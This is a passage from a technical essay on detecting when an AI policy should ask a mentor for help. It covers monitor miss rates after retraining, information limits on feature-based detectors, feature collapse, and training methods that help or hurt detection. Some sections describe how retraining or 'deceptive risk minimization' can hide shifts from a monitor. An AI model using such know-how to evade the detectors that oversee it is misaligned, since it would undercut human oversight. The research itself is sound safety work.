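| Driver | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
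| Version 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

Version 5 of the driver was much safer than version 2 on its own, but slightly more dangerous when both had the monitor. It had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented, so a larger share of its remaining crashes were ones the monitor couldn't prevent. Anyone who assumed that the monitor was still as effective as it had been with version 2 would have underestimated version 5's crash rate with the monitor by 39%, averaged over all traffic levels.

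These cars crashed every few kilometres, so the numbers are weak evidence about real vehicles. But the experiment shows that further training can make a policy's failures harder for an unchanged monitor to catch, even when the monitor uses a different sensor. Designers therefore need to remeasure the conditional miss rate whenever they retrain the policy.

Serious dependence can be detected from fairly few failures. If a detector misses 60 of the first 100, its true miss rate is probably between 50% and 70%, which is enough to reject an assumed rate of 10%. Establishing near-perfect detection takes many more failures. To be 99% confident that a detector misses fewer than 1% of failures, designers would need to see it catch about 460 in a row. If the policy fails in 1% of cases, that takes about 46,000 test cases. The result applies only if the failures in testing resemble those in use.

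## Why can the policy's features omit what should trigger a question?

If the encoder gives two screens the same features, a detector that reads only the policy's features cannot tell them apart. A similar argument for distributions of screens sets a limit on how good any such detector can be.

### A limit for every score

Let $P$ be the distribution of the features $h$ in normal use and $Q$ their distribution after a shift, with densities $p$ and $q$. A detector with a threshold flags every vector in some region $E$ of feature space. Its detection rate is $Q(E)$ and its false alarm rate is $P(E)$. For every region,

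$$Q(E) - P(E) \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\int |p(h)-q(h)|\,dh$$

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Including a point in $E$ widens the gap between the two rates if $q > p$ there and narrows it if $q < p$. The gap is therefore widest when the detector flags exactly the points where $q > p$, and it then equals TV. *Lecture-27*, course notes from the Indian Institute of Science, proves that detectors that make some decisions at random can't do better. Mullhaupt and Peng (2025), in *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with f-Divergences*, derive the same limit as a special case of a more general one.

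AUROC has a matching limit, $\tfrac12 + \mathrm{TV} - \tfrac12\mathrm{TV}^2$. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives this formula for the best possible detector, but only special pairs of distributions reach it, so it is safer to treat it as an upper bound.

| Total variation distance | Highest detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.500 |
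| 0.1 | 11% | 0.595 |
| 0.3 | 31% | 0.755 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 91% | 0.995 |

Adding a larger network on top of the features can't raise these limits. Mondal and colleagues point out that features can only lose information about the input (the data processing inequality), and the same is true of anything computed from the features. An invertible map, such as a normalizing flow, leaves the limits unchanged.

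### An encoder that drops the coin

In a toy version of CoinRun, each screen has a wall $w$ squares ahead of the agent and a coin somewhere in the level, and the encoder outputs only $w$. The coin is always beside the wall in training, so the policy needs only $w$. If the coin is instead two squares ahead and the wall is six squares ahead, the encoder still outputs 6. If each wall distance is as common in levels with moved coins as in training levels, the total variation distance between the two feature distributions is zero. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate then flags 1% of the screens with moved coins and misses the other 99%, even though the policy goes wrong on them.

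The shift can still show up later in the episode. Suppose each wall distance from 0 to 9 makes up 10% of training steps. On levels with moved coins, the agent runs to the wall and stays there, so distance 0 makes up 40% of steps. The other distances share the rest equally, which gives a total variation distance of 0.3. A detector that flags distance 0 reaches the limit exactly, with a 40% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate. But all its correct flags come after the agent has passed the coin. If we count only the steps before the wall, the total variation distance is still zero. A detector that never triggers a question in time can therefore have a respectable AUROC over whole episodes.

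Combining scores over many steps helps if each step carries a little evidence. Mullhaupt and Peng measure the overlap of two distributions by the Hellinger affinity, $\rho = \int \sqrt{p\,q}$, which is 1 if they are identical. For $n$ independent steps, the overlap becomes $\rho^n$. If $\rho = 0.99$, their bounds imply that the best detector with equal miss and false alarm rates has an error rate of at least 43% for a single step and between 3% and 18% for 100 steps. Consecutive frames are far from independent, so a real agent would gain much less.

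If $\rho = 1$, then $\rho^n = 1$ for any number of steps $n$. In principle, sequences of features could differ even if the features at each step did not. In the toy game they don't, because the policy receives the same numbers as in training, so it makes the same moves and produces the same sequence until it reaches the wall.

### Why training might remove the cue

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Domain Feature Collapse* that, under idealized conditions, training would produce something like the toy encoder. They study image classifiers whose training images all come from one domain, such as chest X-rays. Each image $x$ consists of class features $x_y$, which determine the label $y$, such as the disease, and domain features $x_d$, which make the image an X-ray.

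The theorem uses mutual information, $I(a;b)$, the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another. It is zero if the two are independent. Training minimizes the information bottleneck loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;h) - \beta\, I(h;y)$$

The first term penalizes everything the features retain about the image, and the second rewards what they reveal about the label. Yang and colleagues prove that if the features contain all the available information about the label and also minimize this loss, then $I(x_d;h) = 0$. The main steps are:

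1. The encoder is deterministic, so $I(x;h)$ equals $H(h)$, the entropy of the features, which is roughly the number of bits needed to store them.
2. All features that are sufficient for the label have the same $I(h;y)$, so only $H(h)$ separates good solutions from bad ones.
3. The smallest sufficient $H(h)$ is the amount of information the image gives about the label.
4. Domain features are independent of the class features, so keeping any of them adds bits without replacing any that the label requires.

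With four equally likely diseases, for example, the label takes two bits. An encoder that also stores one independent bit about the image's texture uses three bits, so its loss is one bit higher even though it classifies equally well.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem requires a deterministic encoder, features that keep all the information about the label, full compression, independent class and domain features, and a single domain throughout training. Full compression is the least realistic of these. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may not reach it, for example because they have far more parameters than they need.

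The independence assumption also fits CoinRun poorly. In training, the coin's position on the screen does help to predict the right move, because the coin is always next to the wall. A compressed encoder could therefore track either the wall or the coin and drop the other. It would then lose the gap between them, which never varies in training but which a detector would need.

I think a further problem matters more than either of these. The theorem's mutual information is calculated over the training data, where the domain never changes, so it doesn't constrain what the encoder does with other images. Consider an encoder that outputs the disease for any X-ray and enormous values for anything else. On the training data its features contain only the disease, so it satisfies the theorem, yet a detector would catch every photograph of a cat. The proof does show that training gives the encoder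 no reason to keep the cue. To conclude that a detector would miss a change of domain, we must also assume that the encoder keeps ignoring domain features when they change.

Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality to cover partial compression. Let $d$ indicate whether an input comes from the training domain, and let $e$ be the error rate of a detector that guesses $d$ from the features. Then

$$H_b(e) \ge H(d) - I(x_d;h), \qquad H_b(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

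If the features carry only a little information about the cue, no detector that uses them can be reliable. When half the inputs come from each domain, $H(d)$ is one bit. With 0.01 bits of domain information in the features, every detector is wrong at least 44% of the time. The minimum error is 32% with 0.1 bits and 11% with 0.5 bits.

The mutual information has to be measured on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, because on the training data alone $H(d)$ is zero and the inequality is trivial. Although good detection proves that the features contain domain information, poor detection may only mean that the detector uses that information badly. Yang and colleagues accept this and say that their experiments do not measure $I(x_d;h)$ directly.

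Their experiments suggest that collapse is partial in practice. They fine-tuned classifiers on 11 single-domain datasets, including tissue samples, satellite images and playing cards. They then tested detectors on images from other domains and on classes they had held out from the same domain. The averages for a ResNet-50, a standard image network, leave out a dataset of rocks that they treat as an outlier:

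| Score | AUROC, new classes in the same domain | AUROC, other domains | Images from other domains missed at a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.783 | 0.874 | 38.9% |
| Energy | 0.780 | 0.876 | 41.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.761 | 0.911 | 25.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.784 | 0.944 | 16.2% |

Missing 38.9% of images from other domains is terrible when those images include handwritten digits and house numbers. The Mahalanobis detector, applied to the same network, missed far fewer. On the colon tissue dataset, maximum probability missed 53.0% of images and Mahalanobis distance missed 12.5%. Catching 87.5% with 5% false alarms requires a total variation distance of at least 0.825 between the feature distributions of in-domain and colon tissue images. So most of the domain information was still in the features, but the output score did not use it.

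These networks started from weights trained on the varied photographs of ImageNet, which may have given them domain features that a game policy would never learn. Yang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with a different objective. It did worse, and the Mahalanobis detector on its features missed 34.7% of images from other domains. This network is probably more like a policy trained on a single game, although the different objective may also have contributed to the worse result. To address the problem, Yang and colleagues add a second, frozen encoder that was never trained on the narrow task.

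### Absent, drowned or ignored

A detector can miss a moved coin for three reasons, each of which needs a different fix. The policy's features may carry no information about the coin's position, so their distribution is the same wherever the coin is. The features may change when the coin moves, but the detector's score mostly reflects other variation. Or the features may contain the coin's position, but the policy ignores it.

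| State of the cue | Distance between feature distributions | Detector fitted to normal data | Classifier trained on normal and shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Zero or nearly zero | Fails | Fails |
| Drowned | Large | Usually fails | Can succeed |
| Ignored by the policy but prominent | Large | Can succeed | Can succeed |

No detector on those features can find an absent cue, but some detector could find a drowned or ignored one. A cue can be both drowned and ignored, because it can be hard for a detector to find and the policy can also fail to act on it.

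A cue that is prominent but ignored is the best case for an external trigger. Give the toy encoder a second output, the distance $c$ to the coin. In training $c$ equals $w$ apart from a little noise with variance 0.01. Suppose the policy's output layer uses only $w$. When the wall is six squares away and the coin two, the action probabilities are the same as in training, so entropy and maximum probability reveal nothing. The squared Mahalanobis distance includes the term

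$$\frac{(c-w)^2}{0.01} = \frac{(2-6)^2}{0.01} = 1600$$

The total distance averages 2 on normal screens. The policy would run past the coin, while the detector would call the mentor immediately. So a detector can succeed where the policy fails even though both use the same features, as long as the encoder keeps the cue and the score gives it enough weight.

### How much of the failure lies in the features?

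Li and colleagues tried to determine whether the features of four networks trained on ImageNet lacked the cues that mark an image as unfamiliar, or contained them but obscured them with other information. For each network, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, then tested it on held-out images. Even with this training, which no practical detector gets, the classifier could not cleanly separate the hardest unfamiliar images from the familiar ones. The remaining error fell slowly as models grew, and was still more than 5% for the largest one tested, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data.

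Li and colleagues overstate the result when they call this error irreducible, because a linear classifier is only a proxy for the best possible detector. Suppose the features of familiar inputs lie on a circle around the origin and those of unfamiliar inputs lie at its centre. No straight line separates the two groups, but the length of the feature vector separates them perfectly. Such arrangements are probably rare in a classifier's penultimate layer, since training favours features that a linear output layer can use. But training does this only for the classes it includes, and a nonlinear classifier might reduce the remaining error.

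Much of the rest is explained by cues that are present in the features but obscured by other directions. Using the unfamiliar images to pick the most useful directions raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by over 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, this closed nearly the whole gap to the linear classifier, so their features did contain the information.

Li and colleagues' simplest example is a network trained to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks. It was right 95% of the time on those classes, but a Mahalanobis detector on its features distinguished dogs from them with an AUROC of only 0.537. Nothing in training rewarded the network for telling dogs from cats, and the features of most dogs fell among those of cats. The features seem to lack the cue needed to detect dogs, and Li and colleagues present the result that way. However, they show the overlap in a plot of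 only two principal components, and a cue that was present but obscured by other variation would also produce a near-chance AUROC for one score. Training a classifier to separate cats from dogs using this network's features would help settle which explanation is right.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) gives more evidence of drowning. Balachandran ran a network repeatedly with different attention heads switched off and recorded how its features moved, giving 77 numbers per input. In 19 settings across seven datasets, a linear reader trained with labels distinguished unfamiliar classes from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. No detector fitted only to normal data matched it. For scientific documents, the reader scored 0.959 and a Mahalanobis detector on the same 77 numbers scored 0.818.

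The widest gap he describes is on newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, where the labelled reader scored 0.882 and every detector without labels scored between 0.51 and 0.60. If the reader's score holds on fresh posts, the total variation distance must be at least 0.51, so the detectors scored far below the limit.

Balachandran attributes part of the problem to Mahalanobis distance dividing by variance. Suppose one of 512 features has a standard deviation of 10, the others have a standard deviation of 1, and the anomaly shifts the first feature by 10. The squared Mahalanobis distance rises by 1, which is 0.03 of that distance's standard deviation on normal data. The ordinary squared distance rises by 100, or about 0.7 of its standard deviation. This would explain why Li and colleagues improved detection on a ResNet-50 by making the covariance matrix less accurate, moving it step by step towards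 one that treats all directions alike. In the toy game with two outputs, the same change would make the moved coin much harder to detect, because it stands out only in the direction where normal data hardly vary.

### What better scores can recover

Defenders of feature-based detection can fairly say that critics often blame the features when the fault is in the score computed from them. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) examined why one such score, Mahalanobis distance, works on some ImageNet models and not on others. At a 5% false alarm rate, it missed 58.2% of unfamiliar images with one strong model but only 31.3% with another, slightly less accurate classifier.

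In the worse case, the lengths of the feature vectors varied much more than they would under a Gaussian model, and the score depended mostly on length, so short vectors looked normal whatever the image contained. This also explains why such detectors can accept plain black images, which produce small activations. Scaling every vector to length 1 before fitting the Gaussian consistently improved detection across 44 models, without using any unfamiliar images.

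Scaling discards the feature vector's length, so it can't raise the limit that the total variation distance sets on detection and may lower it. Detection still improved, so these detectors must have been well below the limit, and much of the error that seemed to come from missing information came from a badly fitted distance score. Designers should try a few well-normalized scores before concluding that a policy's features omit the cue.

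Mondal and colleagues defend features for a related reason. An encoder that removes harmless variation also removes causes of false alarms, so losing information can improve a practical detector. They use an assumption about the unfamiliar data to derive how to reshape activations. For example, clipping large activations suits noisy anomalies, and removing small ones suits anomalies with heavier-tailed distributions. They agree with Li and colleagues that the best choice depends on the anomaly, but they are more optimistic because one set of reasonable assumptions worked well across many image benchmarks.

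I find this reply convincing for drowned cues, at least when the anomalies resemble those in the benchmarks, but it doesn't help with absent cues. An encoder drops variation that didn't matter for its training task, and in CoinRun the gap between coin and wall mattered no more for that task than the background colour did.

Designers who can produce examples of the shift can use a probe to look for a cue that is present in the activations but hidden from the anomaly score by other variation. The probe could be like the one suggested for CoinRun, but preferably nonlinear. If it detects 70% of new shifted cases with a 10% false alarm rate, the total variation distance between normal and shifted activations is at least 0.6, give or take sampling error, and a better anomaly score might find the cue.

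The trusted set needs checking too. In Balachandran's investigation, a detector first scored an AUROC of 0.326 on office memos, well below chance, while a reader that used labels scored 1.000 on the same signal. The memos were supposed to be unfamiliar, but they had been in both the network's training data and the detector's reference data. After he removed them and retrained the networks, the detector scored 0.911. An agent's trusted set could contain the same kind of mistake if it includes runs in which the policy pursued the wrong goal and nobody noticed. The detector would then treat that behaviour as normal, even if the features clearly represented the coin.

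## Can training make the policy's features a better basis for detection?

An anomaly score cannot use information that is missing from the policy's features, so some researchers have tried to change how the network learns those features. They usually try to prevent feature collapse, in which a network gives unfamiliar inputs nearly the same features as familiar ones.

### Keeping different inputs apart

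The most direct remedy limits how much the encoder can shrink or stretch the difference between any two inputs:

$$L_1\lVert s-s'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert \phi(s)-\phi(s')\rVert \;\le\; L_2\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

The lower bound rules out identical features for different inputs. The upper bound keeps small amounts of noise from changing the features a lot.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) built these bounds into a method called SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. SNGP uses residual layers, which add a correction to their input. Spectral normalization scales down the weights so that the correction changes by at most a fraction $c$ of any change in the input. Each layer therefore multiplies distances by a factor between $1-c$ and $1+c$. With $c = 0.5$ and ten layers, the overall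 factor lies between 0.001 and 58, so the guarantee rules out exact collapse but still allows distances to shrink severely.

SNGP also replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. An ordinary classifier's confidence depends instead on distance from its decision boundary, so it can be very confident about an input far from all its training examples.

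Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, kept the spectral normalization but dropped the Gaussian process. Their method, DDU, fits one Gaussian per class to the features after training and uses the density as its score. They compared AUROC on small photographs:

| Method | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against Tiny ImageNet |
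|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a standard network | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.815 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.789 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.831 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.830 |

DDU roughly matched an ensemble that takes five times as much compute to run. But DDU differs from the standard network in both its training and its score, so the table doesn't show how much the distance constraint contributed. SNGP did worse than plain entropy in two of the three comparisons, though a review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), ranks it among the strongest single-network methods.

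For a game agent, the main weakness of spectral normalization is that it preserves ordinary pixel distance. A suitable distance is hard to choose for high-dimensional data, according to *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021). Suppose a screen has 64 × 64 grey pixels with values from 0 to 1, and moving the coin changes 32 of them by 1. This changes the screen by a distance of $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$, while brightening every pixel by 0.1 changes it by 6.4. The constraint would keep the coin's move from disappearing from the features, but it would preserve the slight brightness change even more strongly, so differences in brightness could still easily hide the coin's move.

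Liu and colleagues expect the two bounds together to preserve meaningful differences, because the upper bound suppresses meaningless noise. But the upper bound applies equally to the coin. The lower bound also can't hold for every possible image if the network turns thousands of pixel values into a few hundred features. It can hold on a smaller set, such as realistic screens, but an anomaly may lie outside that set.

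Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, tested these constraints on several datasets. The constraints reduced collapse, mostly because of the residual connections, and improved detection on simple tasks. On CIFAR-100 and a set of tissue images, they made no significant difference to detection. They also made the classifiers less accurate on shifted images. For example, a network that has to keep the colour of handwritten digits may start to use it and then fail when the colours change.

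### Giving the network another task

Training can also include an extra task that requires details the policy doesn't need, such as reconstructing the input. A small coin has little influence on this task, though. If the coin covers 16 of 4,096 pixels, leaving it out of the reconstruction adds at most as much squared error as being off by 0.06 on every pixel. Charpentier and colleagues found that reconstruction didn't prevent collapse, and some features irrelevant to the labels still disappeared completely. Detection improved slightly on handwritten digits, but the gain didn't carry over to harder images.

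The pretraining data mattered more in these experiments. Starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100 raised the detection score from 76.9 to 89.1 for one method and from 81.7 to 90.2 for another.

Contrastive training is probably a better extra task for capturing small details. The network learns to give two altered versions of an input similar features, and to separate them from the features of other inputs. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) applies this to extra unlabelled data to reduce collapse. But if the alterations move or erase the coin, the network learns to ignore it. Yang and colleagues agree that such tasks could in theory preserve domain features, but they expect the main objective to override them whenever the two conflict.

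### A model that barely responds to its controls

A robot's detector can also score an action's predicted outcome before the robot acts. A learned dynamics model $F$ predicts the next features from the current observation's features $z$ and a control $u$, such as a steering rate. In Yu and colleagues' driving simulation, this kind of detector failed because the model's predictions barely changed with steering near an obstacle.

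The weak response came from the training data, which contained no collisions. Many examples were near the obstacle, but they covered only the narrow range of steering that avoids it, so the model had little evidence about what any other steering would do there. In the simulated physics, steering turns the vehicle just as fast near the obstacle as anywhere else.

An ensemble doesn't necessarily solve this. Yu and colleagues also measured the disagreement among ten predictors, all trained to imitate the same dynamics model. The predictors could share that model's error, and for some examples their disagreement fell as the steering moved further from the training data.

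Yu and colleagues' Proposition 1 gives conditions under which a detector must accept a badly wrong prediction. Let $u^*$ be a control from the training data and $d$ the distance from $u^*$ to another control $u$. For all controls within some distance $r$ of $u^*$, assume that:

- the real outcome, after encoding, changes by at least $m\,d$;
- the predicted outcome changes by at most $L_F\,d$, with $L_F < m$;
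- the anomaly score changes by at most $K$ times the change in the predicted outcome.

Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the prediction error at $u^*$, and $\gamma$ the margin by which the score at $u^*$ lies below the threshold. Then, for any error level $E$, the detector accepts every control with

$$\frac{E+\varepsilon_0}{m-L_F} < d \le \min\left\{r,\; \frac{\gamma}{K L_F}\right\}$$

even though the prediction error is greater than $E$. The proof needs only two inequalities, where $\lambda$ is the threshold:

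$$\text{score}(u) \le \lambda - \gamma + K L_F\, d, \qquad \text{error}(u) \ge (m - L_F)\,d - \varepsilon_0$$

The score grows slowly because the prediction hardly moves. The error grows quickly because the real outcome does move.

If $m = 1$, $L_F = 0.2$, $\varepsilon_0 = 0.1$, $E = 0.3$, $\gamma = 0.2$, $K = 1$ and $r = 2$, the lower limit is $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$, and the upper limit is the smaller of 2 and $0.2/0.2 = 1$. The detector therefore accepts every deviation above 0.5 and up to 1.0, although the error exceeds 0.3. At $d = 0.8$, the score rises by at most 0.16, which is within the margin of 0.2, while the error is at least 0.54.

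If the model responded more strongly, with $L_F = 0.5$, the lower limit would rise to 0.8 and the upper limit would fall to 0.4, so no deviation could satisfy both. The detector could still fail, because the proposition's conditions are sufficient for failure but not necessary. A large prediction error also isn't necessarily dangerous.

The real change $m$ is measured in the encoder's features, so if the encoder drops the difference between two outcomes, $m$ is zero and a more responsive dynamics model can't recover that difference.

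### Making the model respond

Yu and colleagues' remedy is a penalty on weak responses. In the driving simulation, training works like this:

1. The dynamics model trains normally for the first 100,000 of its 200,000 steps.
2. The system ranks the training examples by distance to their nearest neighbours in feature space and keeps the 30% with the closest neighbours. It repeats this every 10,000 steps.
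3. For the selected examples, it computes the Jacobian $J$, a matrix that contains the rate at which each predicted feature changes with each control.
4. It adds a penalty of $\max(g - \lVert J \rVert_F^2,\, 0)$ to the loss, where $\lVert J \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $J$ and $g$ is a target.

With $g = 8$, a squared norm of 5 incurs a penalty of 3, and a squared norm of 10 incurs none. The penalty applies only to well-supported examples because greater sensitivity where data are sparse could amplify errors. It encourages responsiveness rather than accuracy, so the model could respond strongly to a new control and still predict the wrong outcome. That may be enough for detection, as long as the wrong outcome looks unfamiliar.

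To test the effect, they let a controller propose random steering. When a proposal's score exceeded the threshold, a filter replaced it with whichever sampled alternative had the lowest score. The table gives the share of 200 runs without a collision for three kinds of anomaly score. The "extra task" rows use a network head that works out which control led from one set of features to the next:

| Training of the dynamics model | Nearest neighbours | Learned flow | Ensemble |
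|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 91.0% | 38.0% |
| Penalty on the best-supported 30% | 80.0% | 96.0% | 44.0% |
| Penalty on all examples | 69.5% | 93.0% | 40.0% |
| Extra task, squared error | 62.0% | 94.0% | 35.5% |
| Extra task, Gaussian likelihood | 49.5% | 90.5% | 34.5% |

The targeted penalty did best with every score, though the ensemble's six-point gain could be due to chance. The extra task gave mixed results, probably because a model can contain enough information to identify the controls in its data and still respond too weakly to new ones. The choice of score mattered more than the penalty, since the flow did better on the standard model than nearest neighbours did on the improved one.

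The method also worked on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack without dropping the top one. With a policy trained inside the dynamics model, the penalty reduced failures from 11.8% to 4.7% of 1,000 runs, while incomplete runs rose from 1.3% to 5.3%. So part of the drop in failures came from runs that never finished. The sensitivity target can also be too high. Raising it from 8 to 12 increased failures to 12.8%, slightly more than with no penalty.

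On a four-legged robot that had to avoid obstacles, the success rate over 50 runs rose from 90% to 100% with the flow, from 24% to 38% with nearest neighbours, and from 15% to 75% with the ensemble. The ensemble's gain came from overriding 59% of commands. In the driving simulation, the penalty added about 19.5% to training time.

These results are good, but they address the specific problem of a model that responds too weakly to the agent's own actions. A moved coin changes the observation, and Yu and colleagues leave such shifts to future work. Using a similar penalty for the response to observations would raise the earlier difficulty of deciding which changes in an image the model should respond to.

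### Training the shift away

A policy that has to work under new conditions often benefits from features that don't respond to those conditions. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) makes this an explicit goal. It trains features that support the task while making the training data look to a shift detector as if its distribution never changed. The method needs the data in the order people collected it, because that order preserves gradual changes in lighting or surroundings.

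One experiment used 300 demonstrations of a simulated robot putting a red block in a bowl, with the colours of the table and bowl changing slightly after each hundred. The detector tests the hypothesis that the examples could have come in any order, and its score grows quickly when the data shift. After the first colour change, the score rose sharply on both the raw images and an ordinary policy's features, but stayed low on the new method's features. The ordinary policy did much worse when tested with a bright green table, while the new one continued to work.

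The evidence for better generalization comes from three small experiments, and the results depend on the settings. In a toy classification task where the best achievable test accuracy is 75%, average accuracy ranged from 51% to 72% across the settings Majumdar tested. Still, the robot experiment clearly shows that generalization and detection can conflict. The ordinary policy's features would have let a detector flag the change that made the policy fail, and the new training removed that signal.

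Losing the signal is harmless if the policy can handle the change. Flagging a green table that the robot deals with correctly would only waste the mentor's time. More precisely, features can safely hide the difference between two situations if the mentor would do the same thing in both:

$$\phi(s) = \phi(s') \;\Rightarrow\; \pi_m(s) = \pi_m(s')$$

This holds for the table's colour but not for the coin's position. Suppose the coin is right beside the wall in the first half of CoinRun's training data and one square away in the second half. An agent that runs right gets the coin either way, so training could remove the gap between coin and wall from the features without losing any reward. A detector on those features would then miss a moved coin.

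The training data can't always show which differences are safe to remove from the features. *DivIL* (2025) describes a related problem, over-invariance, in which training for stable features also discards some that would have been useful in new environments. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that no general rule separates changes a model should tolerate from those it should reject. A little noise in a medical image may be harmless, while an artefact that covers the relevant tissue makes a reliable decision impossible.

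Majumdar also describes ways the method can fail. If the table varied only in blue and green during training, the features may still respond to red. A red table could then disrupt the policy's behavior, but a detector on its features might flag it. Training may also produce features that still carry the information in a form the detector used in training can't read. This is worse for an asking trigger, because the policy may still depend on that information and fail when it changes, while the detector raises no flag. More generally, training a policy against a detector that reads its activations can make the detector less effective.

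### One set of features for two jobs

Ordinary training for accuracy can also make detection harder. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 image classifiers with the same architecture and training images but different training methods. Averaged over 21 detectors, detection improved with accuracy up to the standard classifier's 76.2%, then got slightly worse (rank correlation −0.08), though some detectors showed no decline. Some of the most accurate classifiers had been trained on blended images, which compressed their features and increased the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A better policy therefore won't automatically have better features for detection.

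Training directly for detection can have the opposite cost. A common method shows the network images from unknown classes and trains it to spread its probability evenly over the known ones. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, found that some detectors trained for this purpose lost about 15% in accuracy on slightly noisy images. They prove a lower bound on the error under noise or similar shifts:

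$$\text{error} \;\ge\; C - \sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} - \log K\big]^{1/2} - 2d$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ is the detection loss, which reaches its minimum of $\log K$ when the network gives all $K$ classes equal probability on unknown images. As the network approaches that minimum, the middle term shrinks and the bound rises. The last term is small when networks of this kind can't treat noisy images and unknown classes very differently. The constant $C$ depends on the networks and the data, so the theorem doesn't give the size of the loss, and the bound may be negative.

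Zhang and colleagues avoid most of the conflict by using a different kind of uncertainty for each task. Similarly, an agent could be confident about how to drive in snow while a separate score marks the snow as unfamiliar.

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) instead use separate layers for detection and for learning new classes. Neural collapse, which is different from feature collapse, means that the features of each known class form a tight cluster. This leaves room between clusters for unfamiliar inputs to stand out. The researchers found that layers with tighter clusters were better for detection but worse for learning new classes, so they trained the encoder to keep its features spread out and added fixed layers on top that pull them into clusters.

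In one network, this reduced the share of unfamiliar images missed at a 5% false alarm rate from 94.9% to 65.1%. Flagging at random would miss 95%, so the original detector was about as bad as chance and the new one was still poor. Tight clusters help only if unfamiliar inputs fall outside them. A policy that groups screens by the right move would probably put a screen with a moved coin in the middle of the "run right" cluster.

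*BootOOD* (2025) adds a separate detection head to a classifier so that detection doesn't constrain the classifier's decisions. Mondal and colleagues leave the network unchanged and reshape its activations to maximize the separation between normal and anomalous distributions, while discarding information that doesn't help tell them apart. If the policy's encoder has discarded information about the coin, neither approach can recover it, and the designers have to retrain that encoder or give the detector another one.

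## Does a separately trained encoder notice what the policy misses?

If the policy's features don't change when the coin moves, designers can leave the policy as it is and fit the detector to features from another network, usually an encoder already trained on a large and varied collection of images. That encoder may give different features to two screens for which the policy's encoder gives the same ones. But raw screen images also differ whenever the coin moves, and the CoinRun detector that used them barely outperformed the uncertainty triggers. The new encoder's features therefore have to preserve the important difference and make it stand out from the unimportant ones.

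### What other training preserves

Most of the encoders that designers borrow are ImageNet classifiers, CLIP or DINOv2. ImageNet classifiers learn to sort photographs into object categories. CLIP learns to match images with their captions. DINOv2 learns from unlabelled images, largely by giving matching features to different crops of the same picture.

Their training images come from many domains, so the collapse theorem of Yang and colleagues, which assumes a single domain, doesn't apply. Knowing that an image is an X-ray rules out most captions and object categories, so training favours features that distinguish X-rays from other images.

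The position of a coin is a harder case. Most captions would fit a game screen equally well wherever the coin was, so CLIP's training gives little reason to keep its exact position. Summarizing the image in one vector can also lose it. Suppose an encoder divides the screen into $N$ patches, computes a vector $v_i$ for each and averages them:

$$\phi(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i$$

If each $v_i$ depended only on its own patch, swapping the coin with a patch of empty sky would leave $\phi(s)$ unchanged. In real encoders each $v_i$ also depends on other patches, so $\phi(s)$ keeps some information about position. A detector could keep the patch vectors separate instead, but then it would also respond to the position of every ledge and monster.

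### Other domains and new classes

Yang and colleagues also used Domain Bench, their set of 11 single-domain datasets, to compare detectors on each classifier's features with a detector on DINOv2. The DINOv2 detector was not trained on any of the datasets and only stored their training images as neighbours. As before, the unfamiliar images came either from other domains or from the third of each dataset's classes that had been held out.

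They set each threshold to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images and counted the normal images that the detector flagged by mistake. Their 38.9% for maximum probability on other domains is therefore a false alarm rate, not a share of unfamiliar images missed. Flagging at random would give 95%. The averages again leave out the rock dataset:

| Features | Score | False alarms, new classes in the same domain | False alarms, other domains |
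|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | Nearest neighbours | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbours | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Maximum probability | 61.8% | 38.9% |

The frozen encoder was almost perfect on other domains and poor on new classes. When both networks used the same score, the encoder got 0.9% on other domains and the ResNet got 25.8% (lower is better).

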